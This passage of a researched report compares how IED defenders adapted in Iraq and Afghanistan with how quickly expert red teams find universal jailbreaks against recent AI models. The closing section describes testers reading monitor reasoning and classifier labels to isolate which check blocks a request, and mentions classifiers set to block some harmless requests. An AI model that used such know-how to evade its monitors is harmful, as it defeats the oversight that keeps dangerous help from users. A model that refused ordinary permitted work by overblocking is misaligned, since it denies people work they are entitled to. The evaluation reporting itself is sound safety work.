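Industrial researchers use the same kind of curve to describe how workers get faster with practice. Johnson and colleagues added an opponent who is also learning. They called the insurgents the Red Queen, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place, and the military the Blue King. They assumed that the rate of fatal days is proportional to the Red Queen's lead, R, and that this lead changes mainly around fatal days, when the insurgents gain confidence and the military tries harder to respond.

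If the military matches every advance at once, the lead, R, stays near zero and b is about 0. If it never responds, R grows by one with each advance. After n advances, R is n, attacks come n times as fast, and b is 1. Between these cases, each side might win about half the rounds, as in a series of coin tosses. The typical distance from the starting point after n tosses is the square root of n, so b is 0.5.

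The values for the provinces were widely scattered around 0.5. This suggests that insurgents in a typical violent province kept gaining on the military, but that the military offset much of their gains. The military did relatively well against roadside bombs. According to Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice*, the Science paper found that insurgents pulled ahead more slowly with IEDs than with other attacks, and that the rate of fatal attacks held steady in the Afghan provinces of Kabul and Zabul.

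Johnson and colleagues also found that provinces with a long first gap tended to escalate faster. In Afghanistan the relation was roughly b = 0.91 × log₁₀(τ_1) − 1.25. A first gap of 100 days gives b = 0.57 and a tenth gap of about 27 days, while a first gap of about 24 days gives no escalation. They used this relation to predict later fatal days from the first two alone.

Part of this relation may be a side effect of fitting curves to noisy data. If noise makes a fitted curve too steep, it usually makes the starting value too high as well. Fast escalation and long first gaps would then tend to appear together even if they were unrelated in the war itself.

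Another criticism, made in the blog post *Predicting insurgent attacks with power laws, oh my*, was that the Science paper fitted curves but didn't test its forecasts on data it had set aside. The draft partly answers this objection by predicting a province's fatal days from a relation fitted without that province, and the predictions match well for Kandahar, Kabul and Farah. Iraq is a bigger problem, because the gaps there began to lengthen around the time of the American troop surge. The draft handles this by cutting off each province's data at the turning point. A commander couldn't have known the turning point in advance, so the formula would have been least reliable when the war was changing most.

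The Monkey Cage objected to the choice of data. The formula uses about 440 fatal IED attacks out of at least 21,000 bombs in Afghanistan, or 2%, and 1,200 out of 86,000 in Iraq, or 1.4%. It leaves out attacks on Afghan and Iraqi forces and on civilians, and the model has no role for civilians even though much of the war was a struggle for their support. Johnson and colleagues left out attacks that killed no soldiers because these happened almost every day, so the gaps between them could hardly shrink. The formula therefore describes soldiers' deaths, which depend on where the troops go and how they travel as well as on the bombers' skill.

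Johnson later wrote in *Escalation, timing and severity of insurgent and terrorist events* (2011) that the published critiques contained fundamental flaws, but conceded some of the critics' argument by describing a three-way struggle that includes civilians.

Even if the curve is right, learning may not be the cause. Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, found a similar pattern in attacks by 910 terrorist groups around the world between 1968 and 2008. The median time to the next attack was 124 days after a group's first attack, 35 days after its twelfth and 21 days after its twenty-fifth. They attribute this to growth, because attacks bring in recruits, who form new cells that work in parallel. If each cell needs 100 days to prepare an attack, a group with one cell attacks every 100 days and a group with ten cells attacks every 10 days on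 average, although no cell has become faster.

Clauset and Gleditsch's model of growth predicts b = 1, and they estimate 1.0 from the data, give or take 0.1. In a revised version of the paper, they argue that this counts against Johnson's account, because substantial learning on top of growth should have pushed b higher. But the median gaps they report shrink more slowly than b = 1 implies. Starting from 124 days, b = 0.5 would give 36 days at the twelfth attack and 25 at the twenty-fifth, close to the reported medians. Their estimate comes from a fuller model, which accounts for the data being unable to show gaps shorter than a day. The exponent is too sensitive to the method to settle whether insurgents were learning, recruiting or both.

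### Was heavier armour worth the money?

Armour's costs and benefits have been studied more carefully than those of any other countermeasure. Rohlfs and Sullivan (2011), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations*, compared light vehicles costing about $50,000 each, medium-armoured ones costing $170,000 and heavy ones costing $600,000. The heavy group included the MRAP (Mine Resistant Ambush Protected), a vehicle with a V-shaped hull that the Pentagon rushed to Iraq. Military secrecy rules kept the vehicles' names and the country out of the paper, but Rohlfs and Sullivan's 2010 conference slides, *The Cost-Effectiveness of the Army's Medium and Heavy Tactical Wheeled Vehicles*, identify the country as Iraq.

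Rohlfs and Sullivan had monthly data on about a fifth of the Army's battalions there over 71 months. They tested whether a unit's deaths fell as it received better-protected vehicles, adjusting for changes in the fighting in each province and for lasting differences between units.

In infantry units, replacing light vehicles with medium ones saved lives at a cost of $1.1 million to $24.6 million per life. The estimates considered most reliable were below $7.5 million, a common benchmark for the value of preventing one death. Replacing medium vehicles with heavy ones made no appreciable further difference to deaths. Support units gained little or nothing from either change. Armoured and cavalry units did worse because they used the new vehicles in place of even heavier tracked ones.

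Supporters of the MRAP had their own figures. Diplomatic Courier's *Morbid Math* reports a casualty rate of 6% for troops in MRAPs, compared with 15% in Abrams tanks and 22% in Humvees with added armour. The Pentagon also published estimates of how many lives MRAPs had saved. According to *The MRAP*, an article on the dispute, Rohlfs and Sullivan said the Pentagon had counted every soldier in an attacked MRAP as a life saved. That would be right only if everyone aboard would have died in a Humvee, but the 22% casualty rate for Humvees includes the wounded, so most would not have been hurt.

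Breaking Defense's *The Great MRAP Debate* (2012) describes a rebuttal by Franz Gayl, a civilian science adviser to the Marine Corps who had campaigned for the vehicles. Gayl wanted to judge them by deaths per attack. Rohlfs and Sullivan replied that this measure doesn't account for how vehicles change when, where and how attacks happen. For example, a heavy truck confined to a few main roads may meet more bombs, and bombers may build bigger ones for it. If a vehicle halves the deaths per attack but is attacked twice as often, total deaths stay the same.

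The two sides were partly answering different questions. Casualty rates per vehicle show how well people survive an explosion, and the MRAP was much better than a Humvee by that measure. Rohlfs and Sullivan measured whether whole units lost fewer soldiers, including those who died on foot, so an improvement for people in the vehicles could be hard to detect in that total.

The heavy vehicles also arrived when the fighting was dying down, and the study found tentative signs that they would have been worth the money in a more violent period. By the paper's figures, a heavy vehicle cost about $435,000 more than a medium one over a three-year deployment. The Army replaced about 9,000, for an extra $3.9 billion. If a life is valued at $7.5 million, the new vehicles had to save about 520 lives to justify that expense, or 14 to 15 a month for three years. The Army's deaths in Iraq from all causes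 averaged 34 a month over the whole period, and they were falling fast by the time the vehicles came. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the vehicles were worth their cost, but less reason to doubt that they protected people.

### Why attacks in Iraq fell in 2007

IED attacks in Iraq began to fall steeply in June 2007, but the counter-IED effort may not be the only cause, because other things changed at the same time. The United States was six months into the surge, which Shell describes as a 15% increase in its troops. Shell also dates the start of the Awakening, in which Sunni tribesmen increasingly worked with the Americans against the insurgents, to that month. Raids on the bomb networks intensified over the same period.

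Heavy vehicles can't have started the decline in Army casualties, and jamming doesn't explain it well either. Rohlfs and Sullivan number their months instead of naming them, but Breaking Defense reports that the data run from May 2004 to March 2010, which puts the peak in Army casualties in June 2007. The Army had no heavy vehicles in Iraq until after October of that year and only 423 by January 2008. Radio-controlled bombs, which jamming targets, were already in decline in 2006, while total IED incidents roughly doubled in the year to January 2007.

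Carr points out that other kinds of violence and civilian deaths also fell. A weaker insurgency would explain that, but better jammers or mine rollers would not. Carr also notes that JIEDDO was working in both wars, yet attacks were rising in Afghanistan as they fell in Iraq. The comparison isn't a clean test, since much of the equipment suited Iraq's roads better, but it makes it harder to give JIEDDO most of the credit for the decline in Iraq.

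The same problem affects Shell's more encouraging figure for Iraq, the rise in attacks per casualty. Armour and jammers surely contributed. But people who stop sheltering bombers may also tell soldiers where the bombs are, and a group that has lost its best bomb-makers will plant worse bombs. Either would raise the ratio without any new equipment. Counter-IED work may also have helped the surge by keeping losses low enough for troops to stay among the population, an effect that counts of attacks can't measure.

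The later fall in Coalition casualties in Afghanistan is more simply explained by Afghan forces taking the lead in 2012. The share of Coalition casualties caused by IEDs fell from 60% to 40%, and attacks on Afghan forces rose by 124% that year. Going by the averages in the *Appendix for Insurgent Learning*, an explosion that hit Afghan forces was almost twice as likely to kill or wound someone as one that hit the Coalition.

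## Which institutions helped defenders learn, and which held them back?

The American military became good at understanding bombs and at buying equipment quickly. It was much worse at getting the equipment into proper use, and it seldom found out what had worked. This assessment is based on audits and veterans' accounts, which help show which of the five steps of adapting (noticing, understanding, building, spreading and checking) each organisation sped up. Casualty figures rarely show whether one laboratory or purchasing office made a difference, because too much else was changing in both wars.

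### A standing unit in Northern Ireland

The British Army kept a specialist bomb-disposal unit, 321 Explosive Ordnance Disposal Company, in Northern Ireland for most of the conflict. Operators came for tours of a few months, but the unit stayed and kept its knowledge of earlier bombs. Army and police specialists examined the devices that operators recovered and kept central records of them. An operator facing an unfamiliar bomb could therefore check whether a colleague had already dealt with one like it.

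The operators also worked closely with government scientists and engineers. In 1972, after bombs had killed several disposal officers, Lieutenant Colonel Peter Miller turned the chassis of a motorised garden wheelbarrow into a remote-controlled robot that could approach a bomb in the operator's place. The army used improved versions of the robot, known as the Wheelbarrow, for decades.

This arrangement should have helped most with noticing and understanding new bombs. But without response times, the evidence that it did is thin, and nobody can compare the British with a similar army that lacked such a unit. The British also had an easier job in some ways, because they faced far fewer radio-controlled bombs than coalition forces later did in Iraq, and they stayed for more than 30 years in one small place where most people spoke their language.

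The Americans started in Iraq with far less to build on. Carr blames an "institutional learning disability" about mines and recalls a cocky belief that troops could just go where the mines weren't. Guerrillas had used improvised mines in most insurgencies since 1945, so the information was available. But the American military had no organisation responsible for preserving it, with enough influence to get ordinary units to prepare.

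### Laboratories near the fighting

The Army set up the Combined Explosives Exploitation Cell in Iraq in 2003. According to GAO's October 2009 audit, the cell's soldiers, police specialists and intelligence staff collected evidence at attack scenes, worked out how the bombs were built and the ambushes were set up, and reported their findings to units in Iraq. They also collected fingerprints to identify individual bomb-makers. The FBI's Terrorist Explosive Device Analytical Center (TEDAC), which opened the same year, examined recovered parts in the United States and focused on longer-term questions. In Afghanistan, Task Force Paladin put bomb disposal, forensic work and training under one command.

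Forensic exploitation helps both the engineers who build countermeasures and the investigators who pursue bomb-makers, although the investigators often have to wait for results. Suppose a laboratory finds the same fingerprint on the tape from six bombs but can't identify whose it is. Months later, soldiers fingerprint men passing through a checkpoint, and one of them matches. Investigators can now link all six bombs to him, and every set of prints the army adds to its records makes the old evidence more useful.

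A laboratory in the country mattered because captured bombs could wait weeks for a flight to the United States. Its staff could tell local units about a new design while the cell that built it was still using it.

Recovering bombs for intelligence slowed units down and kept soldiers in one place, where they were easier to attack. Tranchemontagne writes that a commander who finds a bomb can either mark it and drive round it, or seal off the area and wait for specialists to recover it. He favours mobility during an invasion and intelligence during a long occupation.

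The best-known result of this work comes from Iraq, where JIEDDO spent 18 months increasing its support for raids on bomb networks, combining fingerprints and other physical traces from the bombs with intelligence from other sources. Shell reports that these operations killed or captured 691 "high-value terrorists", but adds that their effect is hard to separate from that of the surge and the Awakening, which happened during the same period. The total also leaves out how many of the 691 built bombs, how quickly others replaced them, and how many attacks they would have carried out. It is good evidence that forensic work helped soldiers find people, but weaker evidence that it reduced the number of bombs.

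The search for networks also led JIEDDO's intelligence centre to improperly collect information on Americans. The DoD Inspector General (2014), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, confirmed a complaint about this and found that the centre's leaders had deliberately directed analysts to gather publicly available data on US companies, against Pentagon regulations.

### Buying fast and improvising

The Army created the Rapid Equipping Force in 2002, before the invasion of Iraq, to find equipment that was already on sale or nearly ready and get it to troops without the usual purchasing process. It supplied early jammers and robots. The Marines had a similar channel for urgent requests. GAO counted two IED-related requests from commanders in 2002, eight in 2003 and 26 in 2004. Marine officials told GAO that the channel sometimes delivered equipment within several weeks.

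These offices shortened the building step, as the Navy had done with Acorn. The delivery times are weak evidence of whether the equipment worked. Before JIEDDO existed, the Pentagon had noticed that equipment often arrived without training or even instructions. Fast buying could also leave less time to find flaws before the equipment reached a war.

For example, the Army was to be the largest user of a vehicle-mounted jammer that JIEDDO paid for, but Army officials told GAO that they hadn't been fully involved in evaluating and improving it. After the contract was signed, correcting the design's flaws took at least 20 change proposals. Consulting the Army earlier might have taken a few weeks but saved more time later.

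Soldiers' own improvisations had the opposite strengths. The inventors had seen the new bomb themselves and could try an idea on the next patrol, so a single unit could notice the threat, understand it and build a response. Rhino began this way, as a toaster on a pole. Units in Iraq facing similar attacks also swapped tactics, but Army officials said there was little effort to spread the results across the Army. Most troops benefited only when an organisation picked up an idea and produced it in quantity, as happened with Rhino.

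The most effective local method may have been gathering tips from residents, which required no equipment. Tranchemontagne quotes a handwritten sign at a Marine outpost in Afghanistan that said 80% of the unit's bomb finds came directly from local people's tips. The sign attributed this to the Marines' respect for local people and ruthlessness toward the enemy. One unit's sign is weak evidence, but it fits the wider finding that security improved most when relations with the population improved.

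### Getting new tactics to the next units

The Army's IED Task Force, formed in October 2003, had a small coordinating office in Washington and two field teams in Iraq that included former Special Forces soldiers. The teams worked out tactics against the latest bombs and sent them to the Center for Army Lessons Learned, which added them to the training of troops about to leave for Iraq. This addressed one of the worst delays, in which brigades training in the United States kept practising old methods after troops in Iraq had found better ones.

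Within a year, senior leaders had become more interested in inventions. According to GAO, the head of Central Command, which ran the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, asked in June 2004 for an effort like the Manhattan Project to find a technical answer to IEDs.

JIEDDO, the larger organisation that followed, continued to include training in its work. Its training centre at Fort Irwin, California, was responsible for developing and spreading new tactics as well as testing new equipment, according to the U.S. Army's *JCOE MISSION*, a short description of the centre's work. JIEDDO's director told MilitarySpot, a military news site, that the organisation also sent analysts and advisers to work with units from early in their training and from the start of their deployment.

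Nobody seems to have measured how many casualties any of this prevented. GAO's auditors couldn't establish what counted as training against IEDs, because JIEDDO had no clear criteria. JIEDDO paid for role players and imitation Iraqi villages at training centres, which GAO thought might mainly serve other purposes. GAO's criticism of the accounting is fair, but this training may still have helped against IEDs, since troops who learn to deal well with villagers may receive more tips about bombs.

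### How JIEDDO grew

The small Army task force became JIEDDO in less than two and a half years. GAO's history records the budget at each stage:

| Date | Organisation | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| October 2003 | Army IED Task Force | $20 million |
| July 2004 | Joint task force covering all the services | $100 million |
| June 2005 | The joint task force, now reporting to the Deputy Secretary of Defense | Over $1.3 billion |
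| February 2006 | JIEDDO, a permanent organisation | About $3.7 billion |

The budget grew about 185-fold. Each reorganization solved a real problem. The Army's task force had no authority outside the Army, and by 2006 its joint successor was struggling to recruit and keep qualified people because it was temporary.

The Pentagon never properly checked what it already had. A group that developed technology against terrorist bombs existed before the Army's task force, but officials under pressure to find an immediate solution thought starting afresh would be quicker. Most of the older groups continued after JIEDDO opened, and many expanded.

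JIEDDO's orders were to "lead, advocate, coordinate" all the Pentagon's work against IEDs. It had plenty of money but little power over the other organisations doing that work. Its officials told GAO that they couldn't compel the services to agree on one of several competing projects.

JIEDDO wasn't responsible for everything people now credit to it. A separate task force ran the MRAP programme, which received more than $40 billion. Congress gave JIEDDO over $18 billion through 2011.

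### What the auditors found

The most serious criticism was that JIEDDO didn't know whether it was succeeding. In 2010, after case studies of 56 of its 497 initiatives, GAO reported that JIEDDO had measures of its output but no reliable measure of its overall effect. For example, it could count the share of projects that a military service had adopted, but even if every project were adopted, insurgents might still find bombs just as useful.

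Plans to fix this kept failing. In February 2012 GAO listed 17 actions or events since 2006 that should have produced or improved a strategy for countering IEDs. All of them had either fallen short of good practice or been abandoned. The 2007 plan had no way to measure results. The plan for 2009 and 2010 included measures, but JIEDDO dropped them after deciding they weren't relevant to its goals. JIEDDO's director changed four times in six years, and each new director started new planning. A plan issued in January 2012 had 230 measures, but it covered only JIEDDO's own projects.

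The Pentagon also lacked a complete list of its projects, so the auditors tried to make one by survey. GAO's *Counter-Improvised Explosive Devices* (2012) identified 1,340 potential initiatives at 45 organisations. Nineteen organisations were running 107 projects just to counter bombs triggered by mobile phone. The total of 1,340 is uncertain because the auditors received detailed answers confirming only 711 initiatives. JIEDDO returned no survey for 481 of its projects, partly because the people who knew about the inactive ones had left.

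Overlapping projects can save time when nobody knows which design will work, as long as someone compares them and stops the weaker ones. The Pentagon often failed to do that. Beginning in 2008, the services developed six systems for disabling bombs with radio waves or other directed energy, at a cost of about $104 million. JIEDDO didn't bring the rival offices together until September 2011, after the head of Central Command had complained in writing.

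Jammers were a more expensive case. The Pentagon put the Navy in charge of ground-based jamming in 2007, but according to Navy officials, the Army went on developing new technology for its Duke jammer without telling them. The Army expected the upgrade to cost about $1.06 billion and wanted the system for other jobs too, such as jamming enemy communications. The Navy argued that its own jammer could do the same and was further along. The Pentagon still hadn't decided between the two systems when GAO reported in 2012.

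Finally, JIEDDO had trouble passing on what it had built. It expected to support a new device for about two years and then hand it to one of the services. But the services plan their regular budgets well in advance, so they often had no money ready when the two years ended. For 2010, JIEDDO recommended that the services take over 19 projects worth $233 million using temporary war funding, which Congress might not renew. It recommended only three projects for regular budgets, worth $4.5 million, or less than 2% of the total.

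### The case for JIEDDO

JIEDDO's leaders reported large drops in IED incidents in Iraq. Its director, Thomas Metz, told reporters that incidents had fallen from around 2,800 a month in late 2006 to about 500. He credited a combination of better security, new technology and attacks on the networks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In 2010 his successor, Michael Oates, reported an even larger fall, from nearly 24,000 incidents in 2007 to just over 1,100 so far that year, according to DVIDS. Metz didn't claim all the credit for JIEDDO, and neither figure isolates its part.

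The Pentagon also argued that GAO had judged JIEDDO too much from the services' point of view. The services want devices that fit their training, repair systems and budgets, but JIEDDO existed to help commanders, and a commander losing soldiers every week wants a device now. The Pentagon added that GAO had concentrated on a few projects that had run into trouble, and GAO acknowledged that some handovers had succeeded.

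The Pentagon said the survey exaggerated duplication. Fourteen organisations had 60 projects on chemical sensors, but the Pentagon said the sensors were different and designed to detect different chemicals. GAO replied that without a database nobody could tell how different they were. Its doubts look justified in one case. When an intelligence agency's sensor reached the field in 2009, it turned out to detect IEDs. JIEDDO declined to pay for its further development, and the next year began work on its own sensor using similar technology.

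Carr is more sympathetic to JIEDDO than the audits are. He thinks it did very well at quickly protecting troops who had gone to war in vulnerable vehicles. He blames its mission to defeat the IED, which he compares to an order to stop insurgents from using Kalashnikov rifles. He does not defend all the spending, and recalls attempts to train bees to find bombs and a man who hoped to use meditation to remove the enemy's desire to build them. He thinks the most effective projects were simple ones: added armour, mine rollers and closed-circuit cameras.

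If Carr is right, JIEDDO can't be blamed for failing to end the use of IEDs, but it can still be blamed for losing track of its own projects. GAO accepted that measuring JIEDDO's overall effect would be difficult. Keeping a list of projects, comparing rival devices and checking how they performed in the field would have been easier, and useful whatever the mission was.

Evaluation seems to have improved after the early review, which found that most countermeasures had not been evaluated in the war zone. A later inspection covered 95 projects, worth $1.6 billion, that JIEDDO's successor had continued or ended between 2012 and 2015. Military Times' *Effectiveness of some counter-IED efforts unproved, Pentagon report finds* (2016) reports that the inspectors found eight of them, costing $112.5 million, had not been properly assessed. The two reviews may have used different standards, so the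 size of the improvement is uncertain. The successor wasn't solely to blame for the remaining gap, since the services and commanders hadn't supplied enough data for some projects.

### From roadside bombs to drones

JIEDDO shrank as American troops left Afghanistan. It became a regular support agency in 2015, and in 2016 it moved into the Defense Threat Reduction Agency as the Joint Improvised-Threat Defeat Organization. By 2019 its annual budget was about $550 million, less than a sixth of JIEDDO's first budget. Its new job was to help the military prepare for and adapt to surprises on the battlefield, a goal such an organisation might actually reach. Shell notes that the mission no longer involved defeating a weapon.

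In 2016, Tranchemontagne found that the military had written some of its wartime creations into doctrine or given them permanent funding, shelved others, and left the rest as improvised arrangements.

The Pentagon then faced a similar problem with small drones. The Washington Times (2025) reported that General James Mingus, the Army's vice chief of staff, said the military couldn't shoot a $130,000 missile at a $1,000 drone. *Army to Lead DOD's Interagency Task Force for Counter-Drone Capabilities* (Smith, 2025) reports that he wanted an organisation with JIEDDO's speed, flexible money and authority over the whole process from stating a need to buying a solution. Mingus credited JIEDDO with delivering the MRAP, but that was mainly the work of the separate task force, so part of JIEDDO's appeal as a model came from another organisation's success.

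The Pentagon created Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF 401) in August 2025. It replaced a coordinating office that was only five years old (Nextgov, *Pentagon stands up new task force to coordinate anti-drone efforts*, 2025). Several of its powers are similar to JIEDDO's or broader. It reports to the deputy secretary, can buy equipment itself, and leads the examination of captured drones, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site on government. The founding memo lets its director approve up to $50 million for each effort and hire outside the usual competitive process, according to the military magazine The Watch. The memo also calls for "speed over process", an approach similar to JIEDDO's in 2006.

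Two other arrangements address problems that the auditors had found. In the U.S. Army's *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Matt Ross, Joint Interagency Task Force-401 Commander* (2025), Ross said the services would keep responsibility for large systems that need their own training, doctrine and staff. He said such systems might not produce the results the task force wanted if it developed them without a service ready to take them over. He also planned an online marketplace with reliable data on each product's performance, and common standards so that parts from different makers would work together. Buyers could then compare rival products, which JIEDDO had rarely made possible.

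Small Wars Journal reports that the memo also requires a review after 36 months to decide whether the task force should continue. The review should make the task force less likely to outlive its purpose, but JIEDDO's history suggests that good staff may avoid a body that could soon close.

Progress so far has been mixed. In March 2026, Ross called the marketplace "clunky" and said customers still didn't know which products were compatible (Defense One, *Drone threat ‘will far exceed’ that of GWOT’s roadside bombs*, 2026). At the task force's second summit in August, he said it had "a ton of work to do" (Vincent, *One year in, America’s counter-drone task force*, 2026). Officials did not describe a new agreement to bring the intelligence agencies into the task force's threat assessments until November, more than a year after the task force began (Vincent, *Counter-UAS task force turns to Intelligence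 Community for input*, 2026).

Its leaders had the IED fight in mind. Ross told reporters that in that fight "we made some progress, but never really got in front of it". The plan for handing over large systems closely matches the auditors' advice, but an experienced officer could have reached the same view without the audits. There is less sign that it learned to measure results. The Department of War's account of the first six months lists achievements such as adding drone defence to training and formalising partnerships, which are outputs like those JIEDDO used to count.

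### Why a small group can learn faster than an army

The political scientist Michael Kenney studied a similar contest between Colombian drug traffickers and the police. In *From Pablo to Osama* (2007), which also covers terrorist groups, he called it "competitive adaptation." Each side learns from the other's moves, and each change makes some of the opponent's knowledge obsolete.

Kenney argued that small networks have several advantages over governments. Few people have to approve a decision, and those who make it often see the results themselves. The networks keep their methods secret, while governments reveal some of theirs in court cases and public debate. Their members also have a strong reason to learn, because failure can mean prison or death. Governments have more money and force, but they also have more layers of approval, more rules and more agencies that protect their own jurisdiction.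 Kenney added that police pressure tends to remove the careless traffickers first, leaving the more capable ones. If the same happened in Iraq, killing or capturing 691 people could have reduced the number of bombers while raising the average skill of those who remained.

Much of the American record fits this account. Insurgents adjusted to Rhino far faster than the Army fielded Duke. The rivalry between the Army and Navy over jammers caused the kind of delay Kenney would expect.

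Other parts of the record fit this explanation badly. The Navy is a very large bureaucracy, yet it delivered Acorn quickly, and some Afghan bomb-makers were slow to give up the trigger that Acorn could jam. The British Army was also a bureaucracy, but it had a permanent unit and central records. A secret cell would struggle to match those advantages, because any records it kept could be used as evidence against it.

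*Improving in War* (2010), Theo Farrell's study of the British Army in Helmand, helps explain these exceptions. It uses a distinction from organisation theory between exploitation, or getting better at something an organisation already does, and exploration, or learning to do something new. (Exploitation here doesn't mean examining bombs.) Armies find exploitation much easier. Acorn was a new use for an old Navy jammer, and armour was familiar technology. Electronic warfare was close to a new subject for the Army, which needed the Navy's specialists to use its jammers well.

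In *It Takes More than a Network* (2014), Chad Serena asks why the Iraqi insurgency seemed so successful until late 2006 and then almost collapsed by 2008. He argues that many of its organisational strengths were also weaknesses. Loose, secretive groups could change their tactics quickly, but they found it hard to change together towards a longer-term goal. This fits the contest over radio bombs in Iraq, where insurgents won many of the quick exchanges and the defenders gained over several years.

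Afghanistan is a difficult case for all three. Trebbi and colleagues found flat results there, which suggests that insurgents kept learning without the collapse that Serena describes in Iraq. It also suggests that the bureaucracies kept pace only at enormous expense, which a theory about speed alone doesn't explain.

### Features the evidence supports

The grades below reflect how well the evidence shows that each feature helped defenders adapt. None of them comes from a controlled comparison.

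- Fairly strong: experts who work alongside the troops using the equipment. Jammers became much more useful after the Navy's specialists reached Iraq in 2006, although newer models were arriving at the same time.
- Fairly strong for speed, weak for results: a fast purchasing channel that starts from existing technology. Acorn and the Marines' urgent requests took weeks, but delivery times don't show how many attacks the equipment stopped.
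- Moderate: forensic teams close to the fighting. They helped soldiers identify and capture people, but the surge and the Awakening make the effect on attacks uncertain.
- Moderate: someone with the power to choose between rival projects, and a service that has agreed in advance to take over the winner. The evidence comes mostly from the trouble JIEDDO had without them.
- Moderate: routine checks of how equipment performs in the field. Without them, the Pentagon couldn't tell good projects from bad ones, though no study shows how much better it did once checks became more common.
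- Weak but plausible: a permanent specialist unit with central records, as in Northern Ireland. Nobody has published the response times needed to judge it.
- Weak but plausible: training that carries new tactics to the next units. It targets a delay that clearly existed, but its effect on casualties is unknown.

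## How quickly do attackers get past AI safeguards?

Experts invited by AI companies and governments to attack the safeguards on better-defended models have typically needed hours to get past them. There is much less evidence on how long criminals need. The expert timings are still more direct than the evidence on how fast insurgents adapted their roadside bombs, which comes from interviews and from dates that people pieced together afterwards.

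### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. For each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would make the model answer a high share of requests about biological misuse, which it had been trained to refuse. Finding one took the expert 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one, roughly 40 times as long.

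The two figures measure somewhat different work, because for the earlier system the expert only had to find and apply an attack that was already public, but for the later one had to invent a new attack. The 10 minutes therefore doesn't show how long it would have taken to invent an attack on the earlier system, and part of the 40-fold gain may have come from blocking attacks that anyone could look up. That would still be useful, because many more people can copy an attack than invent one. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

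The institute doesn't name the systems or say whether the same company made both. The comparison shows that a company could build much stronger defences by 2025, but not that the whole industry had done so.

Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, called attack time "a pretty rough metric" in his talk about the team, *State of Jailbreaks*. He also said that his team came up with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. That makes times from different years hard to compare. If both sides improve at the same rate, the time to break a safeguard stays the same, just as the flat casualty rates in Afghanistan could have hidden learning on both sides.

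### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

In spring 2026 the institute tested the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model. Its experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report on the red team, gives about the same time. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test, including those where the model carried out a task over many steps.

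OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the safeguards before those updates, and the final version may have been harder to break.

GPT-5.6 followed in July with more layers of protection, including probes on the model's internal activity that can pause an answer for a further check. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safeguards on Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models. The institute still found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing, often within hours. Some of these jailbreaks let the model complete long tasks, such as finding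 software flaws and developing ways to exploit them. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak before launch, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

The seven-hour and six-hour results are hard to compare because the first test covered biology and the second covered cybersecurity, which is harder to protect. "Within hours" is too vague to show whether GPT-5.6's safeguards lasted longer than GPT-5.5's. The results do show that an expert team could still get past OpenAI's safeguards quickly after the company added several defences.

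### What testers can see that attackers can't

The institute's experts had help that a criminal wouldn't get. In the GPT-5.6 tests, they could read the reasoning of the AI monitor that judged whether an answer was dangerous, and the exact wording of the policy it enforced. They could also see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

The institute had even deeper access when it tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, according to OpenAI. It received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the model with some guardrails removed. OpenAI also switched off some protections and enforcement during testing so that the team could examine parts of the system separately.

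This access makes failures much more informative. Suppose a request has to get past four checks and only one is blocking it. A tester who can see which one will change only the part of the request that triggered it, while an outsider sees only a refusal and may change something that was already working.

Enforcement also slows outsiders down, because someone who sends hundreds of suspicious requests may lose their account before finding anything that works and then have to open another. An outsider as skilled as the testers would therefore probably need longer than they did. To find out how much longer, a second team would have to attack the same safeguards without the special access.

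Outsiders have some advantages too. Four private red-teaming organisations had a little over a month to attack GPT-5.6 before its launch, while the public can keep trying for as long as the model is available. With enough people trying, one may find by luck what a small team missed.

### The newest results

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its published results are mostly success rates, so they aren't directly comparable to the six-hour figure for GPT-5.5.

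According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met the company's criteria for severity, though they may have found lesser ones. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid and leave the model able to do the work well. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company says it took measures against them. Its staff could see the model's reasoning and the internal policies, which may explain why they succeeded and the outside teams didn't.

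OpenAI also tested Astra on a fixed set of attacks without the surrounding classifiers. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was much larger for high-risk biology, where Astra refused 97.3% and Sol refused 5.8%. These comparisons favour Astra, because OpenAI had generated the attacks to beat earlier models. OpenAI took half of the attacks from an attacking program it hadn't used in training, to check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist familiar ones. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adjusted their approach during a conversation.

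A high refusal rate gives less protection than it seems to, because attackers can try again. If each attack had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model:

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59

Real attempts aren't independent. Ten similar attacks may all fail for the same reason, while an attacker who learns from each failure may improve with every try. The deployed product has classifiers that this test leaves out. In its tests with adaptive attackers, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it resists every attack in a series.

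Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems, ran a related test of hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads while working. In 15 attempts at a scenario, at least one attack succeeded against Astra an estimated 8.5% of the time, down from 27% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5.1 in the same month. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which doesn't rule out less serious ones. Anthropic also set its cyber classifiers to block some harmless and borderline requests as a safety margin, which made the model less useful to some customers.

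| System tested | Kind of misuse | Result | Who gave the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
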